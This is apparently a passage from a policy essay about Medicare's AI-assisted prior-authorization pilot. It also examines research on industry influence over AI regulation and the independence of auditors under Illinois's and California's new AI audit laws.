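The companies were supposed to decide within three days, but in February CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for up to 23 days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes such letters to four of the six companies. The letter to Virtix also mentioned "denial patterns that raise questions". CMS later required Virtix to submit a plan for meeting its deadlines, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare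 Reviews* (2026).

Haste seems to explain some of these problems better than greed. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. Innovaccer would have earned nothing from those approvals.

CMS wrote a conflict of interest into the pilot's contracts. Calling this capture would require evidence that the companies lobbied for these terms against the public interest, and none has come to light. No court has found fraud either. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that an investigation by the media organisation More Perfect Union linked Virtix, one of the companies, to CorroHealth, which helps both insurers and healthcare providers manage payments. If the link is as close as the investigation claims, a company that reviews providers' requests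 may be closely tied to one that sells services to those providers. None of the companies involved responded to More Perfect Union's questions.

Nobody outside the pilot knows how much AI contributes to the refusals. According to Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, an unnamed engineer at one of the companies said that its AI works much like the text-analysis software insurers have used for decades, and that CMS employees make the final decisions. The claim about CMS employees is hard to reconcile with CMS's description, in which the companies' clinicians review each refusal. Paying for refusals would give companies the same incentive to refuse if people did all the reviewing. But software could lower the cost of each review, which would make it profitable to refuse less expensive treatments.

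Software could also make bias easier to detect. CMS could send the same 500 anonymised requests to all six companies and to a panel of doctors who earn the same fee whatever they decide. If one company refused far more than the panel did, CMS would have reason to examine its real decisions. The test requests would have to be indistinguishable from real ones. Otherwise a company could decide fairly only during the test, much as Volkswagen's cars limited their emissions only when they were being tested.

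## Industry influence on AI rules and on the auditors of AI

Volkswagen cheated on a test that regulators had already written, but governments are still writing many of the rules for AI developers and deciding who will check compliance. A company that gets a weak rule at this stage has less need to cheat later. Researchers have looked for this kind of influence by interviewing experts, coding news articles and counting the evidence that companies send to regulators.

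### What experts told interviewers

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked in American think tanks, advocacy groups, universities or Congress, and a few worked in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone employed by a company that develops general-purpose AI. They defined capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence on policymakers and goes against the public interest.

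The experts struggled to agree on what the public interest is, and suggested 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but the next most common goal, beneficial use, came up in only seven. An expert who cares most about safety might therefore see an exemption for small developers as capture, while one who cares most about innovation might see it as good policy.

Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Examples included exemptions for particular companies, rules that bind the businesses using a model but not its developer, and leaving the industry to regulate itself. They also worried that rules would favour some public goals at the expense of others. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, which was central to Stigler's theory. One of them thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when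 training a model could cost a billion dollars.

The table shows the channels of influence that the experts named most often.

| Channel | Interviews | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and remedies officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet officials privately or at events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies' money and computing power shape research |
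| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts or release only favourable ones |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives' prestige or technical standing |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence officials through the press |

The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most, so some experts may have picked channels they would not have thought of themselves. Experts can also know that a lobbyist met a senator without knowing whether the meeting changed the senator's mind. Most of them did not think American AI policy was already captured, even though Wei and colleagues had excluded the people with the most obvious reason to deny it.

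A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", where they have more data than the government. This account resembles Hakenes and Schnabel's model, in which a regulator approves arguments he cannot follow, but one staffer's impression does not test the model.

### What news articles reported

In 2026, Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to count the ways in which companies influence AI regulation. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports. From these discussions and earlier research, they developed a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories:

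| Category | Mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse and epistemic influence | 10 | Playing down a technology's risks |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding an existing law |
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying |
| Market influence | 4 | Using a monopoly to dictate standards |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Moving between government and industry jobs |

The researchers applied the list to 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection the experts had compiled, and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two members of the team read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they saw. They chose exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, had at least one in common in another 44, and had none in common in the remaining 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any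 mechanism that one of them still thought the evidence did not support.

The final count was 249 instances. The most frequent categories were discourse and epistemic influence, followed by elusion of law, which mostly meant disregarding or misinterpreting laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. In 49 articles, the researchers also found arguments that they thought served to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or that it is red tape (15). The coders did not assess whether these arguments were correct, and a particular rule may well stifle innovation.

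The frequencies depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but in only 3% of those from Reuters. Moves between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. Reuters was covering public events, whereas the experts had gathered articles about capture, so the gap presumably does not mean that there was less lobbying during the summits.

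Also, not all 249 instances meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. A company that ignores copyright law breaks a rule without changing it, much as Volkswagen did. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results cannot show whether any mechanism affected regulation. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency therefore goes well beyond what the count shows.

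Both studies suggest that companies influence AI policy more by framing the debate than by offering officials favours. Their agreement is only modest confirmation, because Birhane and colleagues drew on Wei and colleagues' work when they reviewed earlier research, and because experts and journalists can notice public arguments much more easily than a private promise of a job.

### What companies put in writing

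American agencies must invite comments on most proposed rules and consider what they receive. According to the theory of information capture, companies win by sending regulators more technical material than anyone else can produce or answer. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, after testing it against passages marked by hand.

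Universities' comments cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses' comments of the same length, and civil society groups' comments cited 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, so some companies may leave the detailed legal argument to their associations.

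About half of the comments from businesses cited the company's own work, a share that did not differ reliably from other groups'. However, 64% of businesses' citations to their own research were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

The results weaken the case for information capture through public comments, but comments can provide evidence without citations. For example, an engineer might describe an unpublished test that nobody outside her company could have run. The business group also included many firms that do not develop AI. A company with access to senior officials may not need to persuade anyone through public comments.

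Lobbying records cover some of this other activity. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of those working on AI in Washington in 2023. One of their interviewees said that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held in 2023 were with industry. These figures are three years old and do not show what the lobbyists asked for or whether they got it.

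Companies reply that regulators need their expertise, and Wei and colleagues largely agree. Regulators with little technical knowledge may write rules that burden companies without making anyone safer. But the expertise companies offer is often mixed with self-interest. The former staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on cybercrime. They offered real expertise, along with points that suited the company.

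Some outside funders also pay for technical staff in government. The same staffer thought that more technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes made extreme regulation less likely. Experts may have talked legislators out of bad ideas, or industry-funded advisers may have talked them out of good ones. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. AI meets all three conditions, though this does not prove that capture has occurred.

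### Measuring whether influence changed a rule

None of these studies measures how often influence changed an AI rule. Research on other American rules is mixed. According to Tran and colleagues, early studies found little sign that businesses' comments had disproportionate influence, while later studies with more data found that they did. One researcher analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may discuss a comment mainly to show a court that they considered it.

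Researchers could study industry influence on AI rules by comparing the changes people request to a draft rule with the changes the agency makes. Suppose an agency receives 100 requests from AI companies and 100 from everyone else, and grants 30 of the companies' requests and 10 of the others. The difference could reflect undue influence, or companies may be better at spotting mistakes in the draft. Researchers could ask legal and technical experts, without telling them who made each request, to judge whether granting it corrected a mistake or weakened a protection the statute was meant to provide.

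If 25 of the companies' 30 successful requests corrected mistakes, the researchers would need the agency's emails and meeting notes to find out why it had agreed to the other five. They would also need earlier drafts, because a company that persuaded an agency to leave something out before publication would have no reason to mention it in a comment. Agenda-setting, which the experts named most often, is probably the hardest kind of influence to detect in this way.

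### Illinois's annual audits

Companies may also influence the auditors who check their compliance. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, they must each publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and hire an auditor every year.

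The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer choose and pay the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's results. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The auditor therefore has a stronger right of access than outside evaluators have when a developer decides what to show them.

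The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. It may do so to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. These concerns are serious, since a stolen model could do great harm. But an auditor who cannot keep copies may be unable to defend her findings a year later, and another auditor would struggle to retrace her work.

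The auditor's report goes first to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Even if either office asks for access to the report, the developer may withhold the redacted passages. It must describe and justify the redactions, but officials will find it hard to judge those justifications without reading the passages.

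The audit is also limited in scope. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether it has substantially complied with the law, which chiefly requires it to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, but the developer decides how much risk is too much and what to do about it. In the factory example, the company would set its own limit on nitrogen oxides and the auditor would check whether it had kept to that limit. A developer with a cautious framework could therefore fail an audit that a developer with a lax one would pass.

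Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the CCIA, a technology trade group, argued before the law passed that no credible system of independent AI audits existed yet. The objection has some force, because the law requires auditors with access to experts in the safety of advanced models, and many of those experts probably work for the developers or used to. This is a reason to train auditors and set standards for them before 2028, which California has begun to do.

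### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which CIO Dive describes as a framework for independent evaluation of AI models. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from selling the audits it covers. Illinois's first audits may take place before California's register exists.

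SB 813 does not require any developer to be audited. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the bill's text, which lets a recognised organisation accept payment from the company it assesses, at market rates and regardless of the result. The organisation must report to the state every year on its methods and on funding changes that affect its independence. The state can therefore learn an auditor's methods without learning what it found at a particular company.

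The original proposal would have given auditors much more power. A version from March 2025 would have protected developers from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a model that an approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). That protection would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit as evidence, but the audit does not settle the case.

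Early drafts of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The digest of the final law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. Under that ban, an auditor could apply for a job with the company as soon as the audit ended. The final law also adds a general ban on audits by anyone whose interests or relationships could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. But it is harder to tell whether an auditor was hoping for a job while writing the report than whether she took one within 12 months.

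| | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer | The developer may pay |
| What may the auditor see? | Everything reasonably necessary, under security restrictions | SB 813 gives no right of access |
| Who receives the report? | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state | The company audited |
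| Does anyone back-check the audit? | The audit provisions do not require it | Not routinely, but the state may investigate alleged misconduct |

An audit law can also fail because few companies admit that it applies to them. New York City requires employers to have certain hiring software audited for bias and to post a summary, but researchers found that few employers had posted one. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their software is covered, so an outsider usually cannot tell whether a missing summary breaks the law. Illinois's thresholds for revenue and computing power give companies less discretion, although the developer still has the best records of how much computing it used.

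### Keeping the auditors independent

Both states ban payments that depend on the result, which rules out the most obvious way to buy a good report. A developer can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again, as Gujarat's plants could before the experiment there. The pressure may be greater in AI because there are so few customers. For example, an auditor with four clients paying equal fees could lose a quarter of its income by offending one, and the other three might also become less willing to hire it.

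Some researchers would give private auditors an even larger role. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments oversee private regulators, which would compete to sell their services to AI companies. A government might then watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and could learn about the industry from several sources. The paper acknowledges that private regulators might help their customers cheat and overseeing them would still take substantial public money.

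*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a single government regulator because it might be captured by AI companies or by professions that AI threatens, such as lawyers and doctors, who could press it to protect their jobs. This is a fair warning about central regulators, but it does not show that private ones are safer. A private regulator that depends on AI companies for its income is more directly exposed to pressure from them.

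*Both eyes open* (2023) argues that a market with many private regulators and overlapping responsibilities would be harder to capture than a single public body. If two regulators examined the same company, each would risk being exposed by the other. But both might stay lenient to keep their customers, or miss the same problem because they used the same tests. The paper does not model capture, but it warns that companies could outbid any incentive the government offers if being first to market is valuable enough, and calls for formal tests for collusion.

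California could use its register to provide a simpler protection by assigning auditors by lot and paying them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment. A developer could still object to an auditor with a real conflict of interest, but it could not drop one for being strict. The register will cost money even without this protection. The agency expected to spend $5–10 million a year under an earlier version of AB 1405, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

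A state could also check the audits by having a second auditor repeat them. This should be easier for AI models than for factories, because a developer can keep the model, the test questions and the answers, and the second auditor can run the same tests a year later. Illinois requires developers to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, but its audit provisions do not require them to keep the version of the model that the auditor examined.
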